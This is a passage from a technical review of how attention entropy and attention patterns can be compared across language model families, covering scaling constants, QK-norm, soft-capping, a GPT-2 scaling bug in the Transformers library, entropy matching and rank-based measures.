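In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to models from eight families and measured how similar the models' internal representations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most models solved (0.830). Usama and Chang attribute this to attention entropy. They argue that hard problems make attention diffuse, so heads in every model average over much the same tokens.

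To test this, they measured attention entropy in six models on 200 problems each. Three have about 7 billion parameters (InternLM 2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2), and three are smaller (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B). In every model, entropy was higher on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48.

These models differ in ways that affect the logits, such as Gemma 2's soft-cap and OLMo 2's QK-norm, and Usama and Chang mention neither. But each correlation is across problems within a single model, whose constant, cap and gains stay the same from one problem to the next. A model's general level of entropy doesn't affect the correlation either. The finding would depend on the scale only if Usama and Chang had pooled the six models' entropies or ranked the models by them.

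The weakness is again that the entropies are not corrected for length. The problems come from four benchmarks with different formats. If the harder problems also tend to be longer, entropy would rise with difficulty even if the models attended to hard and easy problems in the same way. If entropy grows with length as it does in the TruthfulQA models, doubling the text would add nearly 0.3 nats. Comparing hard and easy problems of equal length would show whether difficulty itself raises entropy.

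Even without this problem, difficulty accounts for only 17% to 23% of the variation in entropy. This only weakly supports the paper's further claim that on unsolvable problems, attention spreads uniformly over the input. Usama and Chang acknowledge that their entropy evidence is correlational.

### Entropy maps of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2

*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did correct for length, by dividing the entropy of the last token's attention in each head by ln n. It mapped the results by layer and head in the base versions of Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 examples from each of 11 tasks. Average input length per task ranged from 78 tokens for school mathematics to 3,760 for questions about long documents.

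Entropy averaged by layer followed a similar pattern in all three models. It fell steeply in the early layers, rose and declined in the middle ones, then rose again before a final drop. The head-by-head maps looked alike for the two Qwen models but different for Llama. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy is a stable property of the architecture, tied to the number of layers and heads.

The paper gives the standard formula with 1/sqrt(d) and leaves out Qwen3's QK-norm. The constant cannot distinguish the two Qwen models because both have heads of dimension 128, although dividing the smaller model's width by its number of heads would suggest 64. Llama's constant is 1/8, which its weights absorbed.

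The omission of QK-norm matters more for the interpretation. The Qwen models share 28 layers and 16 heads, but they also share QK-norm, a head dimension and a developer's training methods. Llama has 16 layers and 32 heads, no QK-norm, and different training. Any of these differences could explain why its map looks different, so the comparison can't show that the number of layers and heads is the cause. Training two models that differ only in QK-norm would test whether QK-norm contributes.

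In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 573 million parameters from scratch and tracked the entropy of its attention heads. Entropy generally fell during training, and heads in the same layer became less alike, although the architecture and the scaling factor stayed the same. In the first layer, however, every head stayed close to uniform attention. The ranking of the layers changed little early in training, which fits the idea of an architectural pattern, but the entropy values themselves were learned.

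They also tested what high-entropy heads do in Qwen3 0.6B. Disabling four heads whose entropy stayed above half the maximum on all 11 tasks cut the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32 to 7. Disabling random sets of heads left it between 27 and 37. The test uses only one model, so differences in scaling between families cannot affect it. But three of the four high-entropy heads are in the first layer, while the random sets together contain only one first-layer head. The score may therefore have dropped because most of the disabled heads were in the first layer, rather than because their entropy was high.

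### Different ceilings

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, are the most careful about comparing entropies. They trained Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and T5Gemma to solve grid puzzles from a few examples. Qwen1.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. T5Gemma has an encoder that reads the puzzle and a decoder that writes the answer.

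The researchers measured entropy on two puzzles, one with small grids and one with large grids. They chose puzzles that all three models solved after training on large grids and failed after training on small ones.

| Model | Attention measured | Entropy across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | From the test grid to the prompt | 4 to 4.4 nats at first, lower in the final layers |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | From the test grid to the prompt | 5.5 to 6 nats at first, then a quick fall to 2 to 3 |
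| T5Gemma | From the decoder's first position to the test grid | 4.6 to 6.3 nats in most layers after small-grid training; about 1 in the final layers after large-grid training |

Nishat and colleagues point out that the maximum entropy differs between rows. For the Qwen models it is the logarithm of the prompt's length, but for T5Gemma it is the logarithm of the test grid's length alone. An entropy of 6.3 nats requires at least 545 keys, so T5Gemma's highest values could reflect nearly uniform attention over the grid. The same entropy in a prompt of several thousand tokens would be well below the maximum.

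The measurement also treats attention sinks differently in T5Gemma and the Qwen models. For T5Gemma, it discards attention to everything outside the test grid and rescales the rest to add up to one, which removes any sink at the start of the prompt. For the Qwen models, it keeps such a sink, which lowers the entropy. In the earlier example of a head with half its weight on a sink, removing the sink raised the entropy from 4.85 to 8.32 nats.

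The paper doesn't mention scaling. Both Qwen models use 1/sqrt(128), yet their entropies differ by more than a nat in the first layers, so the constant doesn't predict the entropy profile. Qwen3 has QK-norm and the older mixture-of-experts model does not, but the two also differ in many other ways. T5Gemma builds on Gemma 2, which caps its logits. None of this undermines the paper's conclusions, because Nishat and colleagues don't generalize about architecture from two puzzles and one model of each type. They emphasize the comparison between T5Gemma's two training regimes, which share an architecture, a scaling factor and a way of measuring entropy.

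### GPT-2's division by layer number

All of these studies concern models whose weights had adapted to their scaling factors. If software runs a model with a different factor from the one used in training, as with the copies of Gemma 2 9B that kept 224 instead of 256, the weights have not adapted to it.

GPT-2 has two attention scaling options in Hugging Face's Transformers library. `scale_attn_weights`, on by default, applies the usual 1/sqrt(d). `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx`, off by default, also divides the logits by the layer's number. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation credits the layer division to Stanford's Mistral project, which introduced it to make training more stable.

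The documentation is unreliable on the arithmetic. It describes the first option as dividing by the square root of the model's width, which would be 32 in GPT-2 medium. The library's older code, preserved in *Update modeling_gpt2.py*, divides by the square root of the head dimension, which is 8. The documentation also gives the second factor as "1 / layer_idx + 1", omitting the brackets needed around "layer_idx + 1". The code counts layers from zero, so the divisor is 1 in the first layer, 2 in the second, and so on.

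With heads of dimension 64, layer 24 therefore multiplies its raw scores by 1/192. Training can offset any such constant, but deeper layers start with smaller logits and change them more slowly under Adam.

In 2026, Transformers' *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* fixed a bug in how the library passed on these options. The library can compute attention with its own plain code or with one of two faster backends, PyTorch's SDPA and FlashAttention. GPT-2's code didn't pass its scaling factor to the faster backends, so they used their default of 1/sqrt(d) without warning. The fix calculates the combined factor once, when the library builds the layer, and passes it to every backend. It makes the same change in Decision Transformer, a model for choosing actions that reuses GPT-2's attention code.

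OpenAI's original GPT-2 models were unaffected because their correct factor is 1/sqrt(d). A model trained without that factor would have had logits 8 times too small at d = 64. In a model trained with division by layer number, each layer's logits were too large by a factor of that layer's number.

The four-key head from the first section shows how quickly this becomes severe. Suppose that a head in each layer has learned effective logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Under the fault, the results would be:

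| Layer | Correct multiplier at d = 64 | Multiplier under the fault | Weight on key 1 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 61% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 85% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 1/48 | 1/8 | 99.8% | 0.02 |
| 24 | 1/192 | 1/8 | Over 99.99% | 0.00 |

Someone comparing this model with OpenAI's GPT-2 on a fast backend could wrongly conclude that dividing by layer number makes attention extremely sharp in deep layers, when the software would be the only cause of the sharpness.

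### Which versions and models the fault affected

The description of the fix doesn't list the affected versions, but the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* helps give an approximate range. A user found that a small GPT-2 model's outputs had changed between versions 4.41.0 and 4.42.0. A reply suggested that SDPA had become the default, and returning to the plain code restored the old outputs. The user had a different problem, since only the outputs for masked tokens had changed, but the thread still indicates when GPT-2 began to use a fast backend by default.

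The fix dates from around the start of March 2026. The library's *release notes* (2026) for version 5.3.0 are dated 4 March, so that release may or may not include it. The fault therefore probably affected the default settings from version 4.42.0 to about 5.3.0. Before 4.42.0, it could only affect people who chose a fast backend themselves.

At least one of Stanford's GPT-2 models needs the missing factor. The Hugging Face configuration file for Celebrimbor, a 24-layer version of GPT-2 medium, turns on division by layer number. The file records version 4.12.5 of the library, which predates the change to SDPA. Loading it in an affected version without specifying a backend would run the model with the wrong scale. The file also turns on a routine that computes attention scores at higher precision, but that routine runs only with the plain code, so it would not prevent the error.

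Stanford trained several copies of GPT-2 from different random seeds, and interpretability researchers use them to check whether a finding recurs. Whether the fault reached a particular result depends on what the researchers measured:

- Attention maps and entropies taken directly from the library should be correct. The fast backends do not return attention weights, so the library has to use the plain code, which applies the division.
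- Losses, predictions and the effects of disabling a layer could be wrong if they come from an ordinary run on a fast backend. A study could then combine correct attention maps with outputs from a wrongly scaled model.
- Queries and keys recorded during a fast run could also be wrong. Applying the right factor to them afterwards would not help, because the faulty attention in earlier layers would already have changed the vectors they come from.

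The interpretability library TransformerLens has its own attention code that includes the division by layer number, so work that used this code avoided the fault. Whether other work on the Stanford models was affected depends on the library version and the backend. If neither was recorded, rerunning one prompt with the plain code and comparing the outputs with the saved ones would reveal the fault.

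## How should attention be compared between models that scale it differently?

Comparing attention weights or effective logits without correcting for the scaling factor shows how sharply each model attends. To test whether two heads prefer the same keys regardless of sharpness, researchers can rescale the heads to a common entropy or use measures that depend only on how each head ranks the keys.

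| Question | What to compare | Correction for scale |
|---|---|---|
| How sharply does each model attend? | Attention weights, gaps between effective logits, entropy | None |
| Do two heads rank the keys alike? | Rank correlation, overlap between top keys | None, since the order does not depend on scale |
| Do they separate the keys alike, apart from sharpness? | Attention weights at equal entropy | One fitted multiplier per head |
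| Do their weight matrices have similar preferences? | Query-key product | Include the scaling factor and any QK-norm gains |

### Leave a trained constant in place

Converting every model to the same scaling factor before comparing them creates differences that the original models don't have, because each model learned its query and key weights together with its own factor.

Suppose a head in Granite 3.1 8B and a head in a conventional model both have d = 128, but Granite's scaling factor is 1/128 and the other model's is 1/11.3. If both heads produce effective logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, they have the same attention weights.

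| Treatment | Granite: logits of keys 1 and 2 | Granite: weight on key 1 | Conventional: logits of keys 1 and 2 | Conventional: weight on key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As run | 2 and 1 | 61% | 2 and 1 | 61% |
| Both converted to 1/sqrt(d) | 22.6 and 11.3 | 99.999% | 2 and 1 | 61% |
| Both factors removed | 256 and 128 | 100% | 22.6 and 11.3 | 99.999% |

Converting to 1/sqrt(d) scaling lowers Granite's attention entropy from 1.05 nats to 0.0002, so anyone reading the second row would conclude that Granite's attention is far sharper.

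If the software applied a different constant from the one used in training, the model must be rerun with the right one. Kim compares rankings only after checking that two versions of a network give the same outputs. It makes sense to do the same here and check that the analysis software reproduces the reference implementation's predictions before measuring attention. This check needs at least one prompt long enough to activate any length factor.

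The comparison also depends on where the software records the values. In TransformerLens, `hook_attn_scores` gives the effective logits, after the scaling factor, soft-cap and mask, and `hook_pattern` gives the attention weights. `hook_q` and `hook_k` are less suitable because the library saves them before applying QK-norm and RoPE, so their dot product can be very different from the score the model uses.

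### Recovering logit gaps from the weights

Attention weights alone are enough to work out the gaps between effective logits. Both weights in a ratio have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so

ln(a_i / a_j) = z_i − z_j.

In the four-key head, the first three weights are 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083. The logarithms of 0.610/0.225 and 0.610/0.083 are 1.00 and 1.99, which match the true gaps of 1 and 2 apart from rounding. The calculation needs no configuration file, and the result already includes the scaling factor, QK-norm, any cap and any length factor.

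Adding the same number to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the weights don't reveal the logits' absolute level, and comparing two models' average logits doesn't show how their attention differs. The weights also can't show how much of a gap between logits comes from the scaling factor and how much from the queries and keys, but comparing models as they run doesn't require separating the two.

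Rounding limits how large a logit gap can be recovered from stored attention weights. The smallest positive number in float16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a key whose logit is more than about 17 below the top one gets a stored weight of zero. Precision already suffers at gaps above about 10. With float32, weights become zero only at gaps of about 100.

Temperature can also be changed after the softmax has been computed. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that multiplying the logits by beta gives the same result as raising each probability to the power beta and dividing by the new total. The paper discusses classifiers and next-token predictions, but the identity holds for any softmax, so saved attention maps are enough for the rescaling described next.

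### Matching two heads by entropy

Suppose head A has effective logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four keys, and head B, from another model, has 8, 4, 5 and 0 for the same keys. Head B is much sharper, and it ranks key 3 above key 2, while A ranks them the other way around. Entropy matching separates these two differences by finding the number that B's logits must be multiplied by to give B the same entropy as A.

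| Head | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as run | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.948 |
| B, as run | 0.936 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.0003 | 0.277 |
| B, logits multiplied by 0.41 | 0.656 | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.025 | 0.948 |

With the heads as run, 29% of the attention would have to move between keys to turn one head's weights into the other's. After matching, 12% would have to move, nearly all of it because the heads weight keys 2 and 3 differently.

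Entropy falls steadily as beta rises, unless all the logits are equal, so the multiplier is easy to find by repeatedly halving a range that contains it. The target entropy can be at most ln n for a head with n keys. If two keys tie exactly for first place, it must also be above ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Hayase and Karakida found such ties in 7% to 9% of the queries they analysed in Qwen-7B-Chat and in 3% to 6% of those in their small GPT.

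Two of Mattei and Loureiro's results support using a single multiplier for this. If there is a single most likely option and every option has nonzero probability, changing the temperature gives the distribution with the required entropy that is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also prove that, among linear transformations of the logits, only changing the temperature always keeps the same option most likely. A more flexible linear correction, such as a separate multiplier for each key, could therefore create or hide differences between models in which key gets the most attention.

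Matching entropy cannot make two heads alike if they rank tokens differently. One of Mattei and Loureiro's examples uses multipliers of 0.37 and 3.98 to bring the distributions (0.01, 0.09, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), respectively, to the same entropy of 0.9 nats. The rescaled distributions still rank the three options in opposite orders.

Matching does remove differences in overall sharpness, whether they came from the scaling factor, the size of the query weights or something useful the head learned. If all of B's logits were ten times as large, the matched weights would be identical. A matched comparison therefore cannot show that one model focuses more than another. The multiplier preserves that information, so the results should include it. Here, a multiplier of 0.41 means that B's logits had to shrink by a factor of about 2.4.

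The choice of target entropy also affects the result. Sharpening A to B's entropy of 0.277, instead of flattening B, reduces the remaining difference from 12% to 5%, because nearly all the weight in both heads is then on key 1. Researchers should report the target they used and ideally try more than one.

### Several queries, one multiplier

An attention head has a separate set of attention weights for each query. Fitting a separate multiplier for each query would erase the differences in sharpness between queries, which partly come from the lengths of the query vectors. Fitting one multiplier per head, so that the average entropy over queries reaches the target, keeps those differences.

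*Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (2023) computes the entropy of each query's weights and then averages the results. This average always falls as beta rises. If the weights are averaged first, their entropy may not fall, because the average can be flat when each query concentrates on a different key.

### Matching the logit spread instead

Spread matching, which divides each head's logits by their standard deviation, is simpler than entropy matching and gives a similar multiplier for head B in the example (0.39 instead of 0.41). But the standard deviation counts every key equally, including those that get almost no attention. If key 4's logit in head B were −20 instead of 0, B's attention would hardly change, since key 4 had only 0.03% of the weight. Yet the spread-matching multiplier would fall to 0.10, while the entropy-matching multiplier would fall only to 0.32.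 Spread matching suits heads whose logits are roughly Gaussian, but entropy matching is safer for heads with a long tail of irrelevant keys.

### Rankings and their blind spots

Temperature doesn't change the order of a single query's keys, so rank measures can be used without matching. Spearman's correlation compares the positions of all the keys in two rankings and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Top-k overlap is the share of one head's k highest-ranked keys that are also among the other's top k. In the example, the Spearman correlation is 0.8, and the top-k overlap is 100% for k = 1 and k = 3 but 50% for k = 2.

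Spearman's correlation can be misleading for long texts. Suppose two heads rank 4,096 keys in the same order, except that one head's top key comes last in the other. Their correlation is 0.9985, even though the key that may get most of the attention in one head gets the least in the other. Conversely, two heads that both put 99% of their weight on the same key, but order the rest at random, have a correlation near zero.

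Top-k overlap avoids this problem but depends on k. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) shows this dependence in rankings of heads rather than keys. In a vision-language model, the same head ranked first on two sets of test data, but the overlap between the two rankings dropped to 33% at a k of about 3 to 8, then levelled off at 80% to 85% from a k of about 40. A single value of k could have suggested either strong or weak agreement, so it is better to report several.

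Neither measure shows how far apart the keys' scores are. Hayase and Karakida point out that a change of one rank can reflect a negligible or a large difference in score, whereas a given logit gap always reduces a key's relative weight by the same factor. The matched weights show the size of these gaps, so the two methods work best together.

Averaging the weights across queries before ranking them also makes rank measures depend on temperature. Suppose two queries prefer key X to key Y by a logit gap of 0.5, and a third prefers Y by 3. On average, X gets 43% of the weight, so Y ranks first. If all the logits are multiplied by 4, X gets 59% and ranks first, even though the order within each query hasn't changed.

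### Different tokenisers and unmatched heads

Models from different families usually split text into different tokens. The largest study to deal with this is *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026), which compared 67 models on 850 documents. The models included Granite 3.1, which divides by d, and Gemma 2, which caps its logits.

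A comparison of 67 models averaged the attention each token received, weighted it by the size of what the head would copy from that token, and summed the results over all heads. It then assigned each token's score to every character in the token, removed the average effect of position, and computed Spearman correlations between models. A model's correlation with the average of the other 66 was 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.02 when the average came from a different document, so a pattern common to all texts does not explain the agreement. Ten copies of one small model, trained from different random seeds, reached 0.94.

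Rank measures therefore work across families with different scaling. But Maiorca and colleagues used the attention weights as the models produced them and averaged over queries and heads, so differences in sharpness could still have affected the ranking. Their result also concerns whole models, not individual heads.

Copying values to characters is unsuitable for entropy because long words would count more than short ones, so it is better to sum the weights within each word. If one model gives a word 60% of its attention as a single token, and another splits the word into three tokens with 20% each, the split alone makes the second model's entropy 0.66 nats higher. Summing the three weights removes the difference. Word-level entropy is then the quantity to match, but each trial multiplier has to be applied to the token weights before they are summed.

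Comparing individual heads raises a further problem, because head 5 in one model has no counterpart in another. Three studies get around this in different ways:

- Maiorca and colleagues measured each head's share of the model's total attention, then averaged the shares within ten bands of depth. Models with different architectures correlated at 0.37, compared with 0.99 for one model on two halves of the documents and zero when they shuffled the heads.
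- *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) measures similarities between heads within each model and compares only the resulting numbers across models.
- *AttnDiff* (2026) gives each model pairs of prompts that differ by one word, and summarises how each head's attention changes. It then compares which pairs produce similar changes in the two models, so no head needs a partner.

*AttnDiff* measures these changes in the attention weights after the softmax. Its similarity score ignores the overall size of the changes, but it still depends on the sharpness of attention because a different temperature affects some heads more than others.

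Another option is to search for each head's best match in the other model. Among hundreds of candidates, some will match well by chance, so the search needs a control that repeats it with attention maps from a different document.

### Sinks, windows and caps

Attention sinks can distort entropy matching. Suppose heads A and B both have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the four content keys, but B also has a sink with a logit of 5, which receives 92% of B's attention. B's entropy is 0.35 nats and A's is 1.05. Raising B's entropy to match A's requires multiplying B's logits by 0.52. This lowers the top content key's share of B's attention on content from 61% to 43%, so the heads look different even though they originally divided their attention on content identically.

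It is better to record the sink's share, remove the sink from both heads, and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one before matching. In this example, no further adjustment is needed. Removing a key doesn't change the ratios between the remaining weights, so their logit gaps stay the same. The rule for identifying sinks, such as always removing the first token, should be fixed in advance.

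Sinks can also create false agreement. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) examines attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers into one map, and finds that sinks made the maps look similar even for different texts. A comparison with a different document, like the one by Maiorca and colleagues, would reveal this false agreement.

A head with a local window attends to fewer keys than a global head, so its maximum entropy is lower. A comparison between the two should use only the keys inside the window, with each head's weights rescaled to sum to one. Keys outside the window should not enter a rank correlation as zeros, because a large block of tied keys can dominate the result.

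Soft-capping preserves the order of the logits but shrinks the gaps between them unevenly, so no single multiplier can undo it. Gemma 2's cap turns logits of 60, 40 and 20 into 41.7, 33.2 and 19.0, so two equal gaps of 20 become 8.5 and 14.2. A difference in shape that remains after matching may therefore come from the cap, though it is still a real property of the model's attention. Studying the logits before the cap requires their absolute values, which cannot be recovered from the attention weights.

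### Heads near the entropy limits

Matching is unreliable for heads that are almost uniform or almost fixed on one key. If a head has 4,096 keys and Gaussian logits with a standard deviation of 0.05, lowering its entropy to 6.32 nats requires multiplying the logits by 40, which turns a rounding error of 0.01 into 0.4. Flattening a head with nearly all its weight on one key magnifies the tiny weights on the other keys, which rounding may have distorted.

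*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) uses a head's entropy to choose a new temperature, but leaves the head unchanged if its entropy is already below 0.5. A comparison between families could similarly exclude heads whose multiplier falls outside a range such as 1/4 to 4, and report how many were excluded. That range is a judgement, not an established threshold. Comparing how heads rank keys doesn't help with nearly uniform heads either, since tiny errors can reorder keys that are almost tied.

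### Length factors

If a model's scaling factor grows with context length, the simplest comparison uses texts for which the factor is still 1. Short prompts work for the first Qwen models, Llama 4 and dynamic YaRN, but not for fixed YaRN or Beam. For those two, and for all long texts, plotting entropy against position with the factor on and off is more informative.

If the factor multiplies all of a query's logits equally, the second curve can be computed from the same run. Raising the attention weights to the power of one over the factor, then rescaling them to sum to one, gives the weights that the same queries and keys would have produced without the factor. In the earlier Llama 4 example at 128K tokens, this calculation turns a weight of 74% back into 14%.

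Rerunning the model without the factor also changes the inputs to later layers, so differences in their attention don't come from the scaling alone. If the model was trained with the factor, the rerun also uses its weights in a setting they weren't trained for, so the curve measured with the factor on is still the one that shows how the model attends.

Settings with similar names can have different effects. In TransformerLens, setting the YaRN attention factor to 1 turns off the rescaling, but in the 512K-token tests described earlier, a setting of 1 left YaRN's full factor in place.

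### Comparing the weights themselves

Some studies compare heads without running any text, using the product of the query and key weights. If x and y are the vectors of the attending token and the attended token, W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights, and there is no QK-norm, the effective logit is

z = c · x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ.

This product should include the scaling factor c. TransformerLens provides W_Q W_Kᵀ as `QK` but leaves c out. Without c, if a head in Granite 3.1 8B and a head in a conventional model with the same d had identical attention, Granite's product would be 11.3 times as large. RoPE inserts a rotation between the two matrices that depends on the distance between the tokens, so the plain product describes only a distance of zero.

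The comparison should also include the gains of the normalisation before the attention layer. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows how to absorb these gains into the weight matrix that follows. To match heads between two models, the paper first aligns the models' internal coordinates, then compares query-key products instead of the separate matrices, because many different pairs of matrices give the same product. The method is for models with the same architecture, and models of different widths have products of different shapes.

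An upper bound on the logits is a simpler summary that works across widths. If each input vector has m components with a root mean square of 1, and σ is the largest singular value of W_Q W_Kᵀ, no logit can exceed c · m · σ. This bound does not give the logits' typical size.

QK-norm makes the weights less informative. With g and w as the query and key gains, the logit becomes

z = c · x W_Q diag(g · w) W_Kᵀ yᵀ / (r_q r_k),

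where diag(g · w) multiplies each component by the product of its two gains, and r_q and r_k are the root mean squares of the query and key before normalisation. Both depend on the text, so the size of the product means nothing until the model has processed some text to supply these two numbers.

According to the TransformerLens code, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalise the queries of all heads in a layer together, not each head separately. This complicates comparison because each head's scale depends on the other heads. Suppose a layer has 16 heads with queries of equal size, and one head's query weights become eight times as large. The shared root mean square rises by a factor of 2.2, so that head's logits become 3.6 times as large and those of the other 15 heads shrink by more than half.

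*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares attention heads by the directions their weight matrices cover. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change those directions, so the measure is independent of scale but cannot detect how sharp the attention is. The paper tests only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and according to the paper, the method may not apply directly to grouped-query attention.

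### A temperature sweep as a check

Changing the temperature within each model shows how much a result depends on scale. For example, one can multiply every head's logits by values from 0.8 to 1.25, recompute the measure each time, and compare the changes with the difference between families. If two models differ by 0.29 nats and respond like the 4,096-key Gaussian head, a 6.9% change of scale would produce a difference of the same size.

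Recomputing saved attention weights with a different scaling factor doesn't change the order of the keys for each query, so any change in a rank measure points to averaging, rounding or a bug. Rerunning the model with the new factor also includes its effects on later layers.

A rerun can also reveal a wrong constant. In a head without QK-norm or soft-capping, beta can be folded into the query weights. If training has brought the loss to a minimum, no small change in those weights can lower it, so the loss should be lowest near beta = 1. A minimum near 8 or 1/8 would suggest the software applied the wrong scaling factor. Weight decay, unfinished training and later fine-tuning can shift the minimum slightly, so this check would miss an error as small as the 6.9% error in Gemma 2 9B. The text used for the check should resemble the training data and stay within the training length.

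Two papers have used such sweeps within single models, but neither compares model families. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) raised the attention temperature of a pretrained model to between 1.5 and 3 to see whether flatter attention would help it learn new facts. A similar intervention in the feed-forward layers worked better. *Softmax is not Enough* tried temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 to find the best one for a small transformer, then used the results to learn a rule that predicts the temperature from a head's entropy.

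### Which steps have been tested

No published study appears to have matched the entropy of heads from different families before comparing them. The table separates mathematical guarantees from experimental results.

| Step | What follows from the mathematics | Tests between families |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the trained constant | Weights or gains can absorb it in ordinary heads | None needed for a comparison of models as run |
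| Recover logit gaps from weights | Exact, apart from rounding | None needed |
| Compare rankings | The order for one query is independent of temperature | Maiorca and colleagues, for attention summed over heads |
| Match entropy | A multiplier exists if the target is attainable | None found |
| Remove sinks before matching | Ratios between the other keys stay the same | None found |
| Map tokens to characters | Nothing, since this is a convention | Maiorca and colleagues |
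| Sweep the temperature | Entropy falls as beta rises, if queries and keys are fixed | None found; used only within single models |

A good first test of entropy matching would be to apply it to copies of one model trained from different random seeds. The copies have the same architecture, tokeniser and scaling factor, so the differences that remain after matching would show how much heads differ by chance. A difference between model families would have to be larger than this to suggest anything other than chance.
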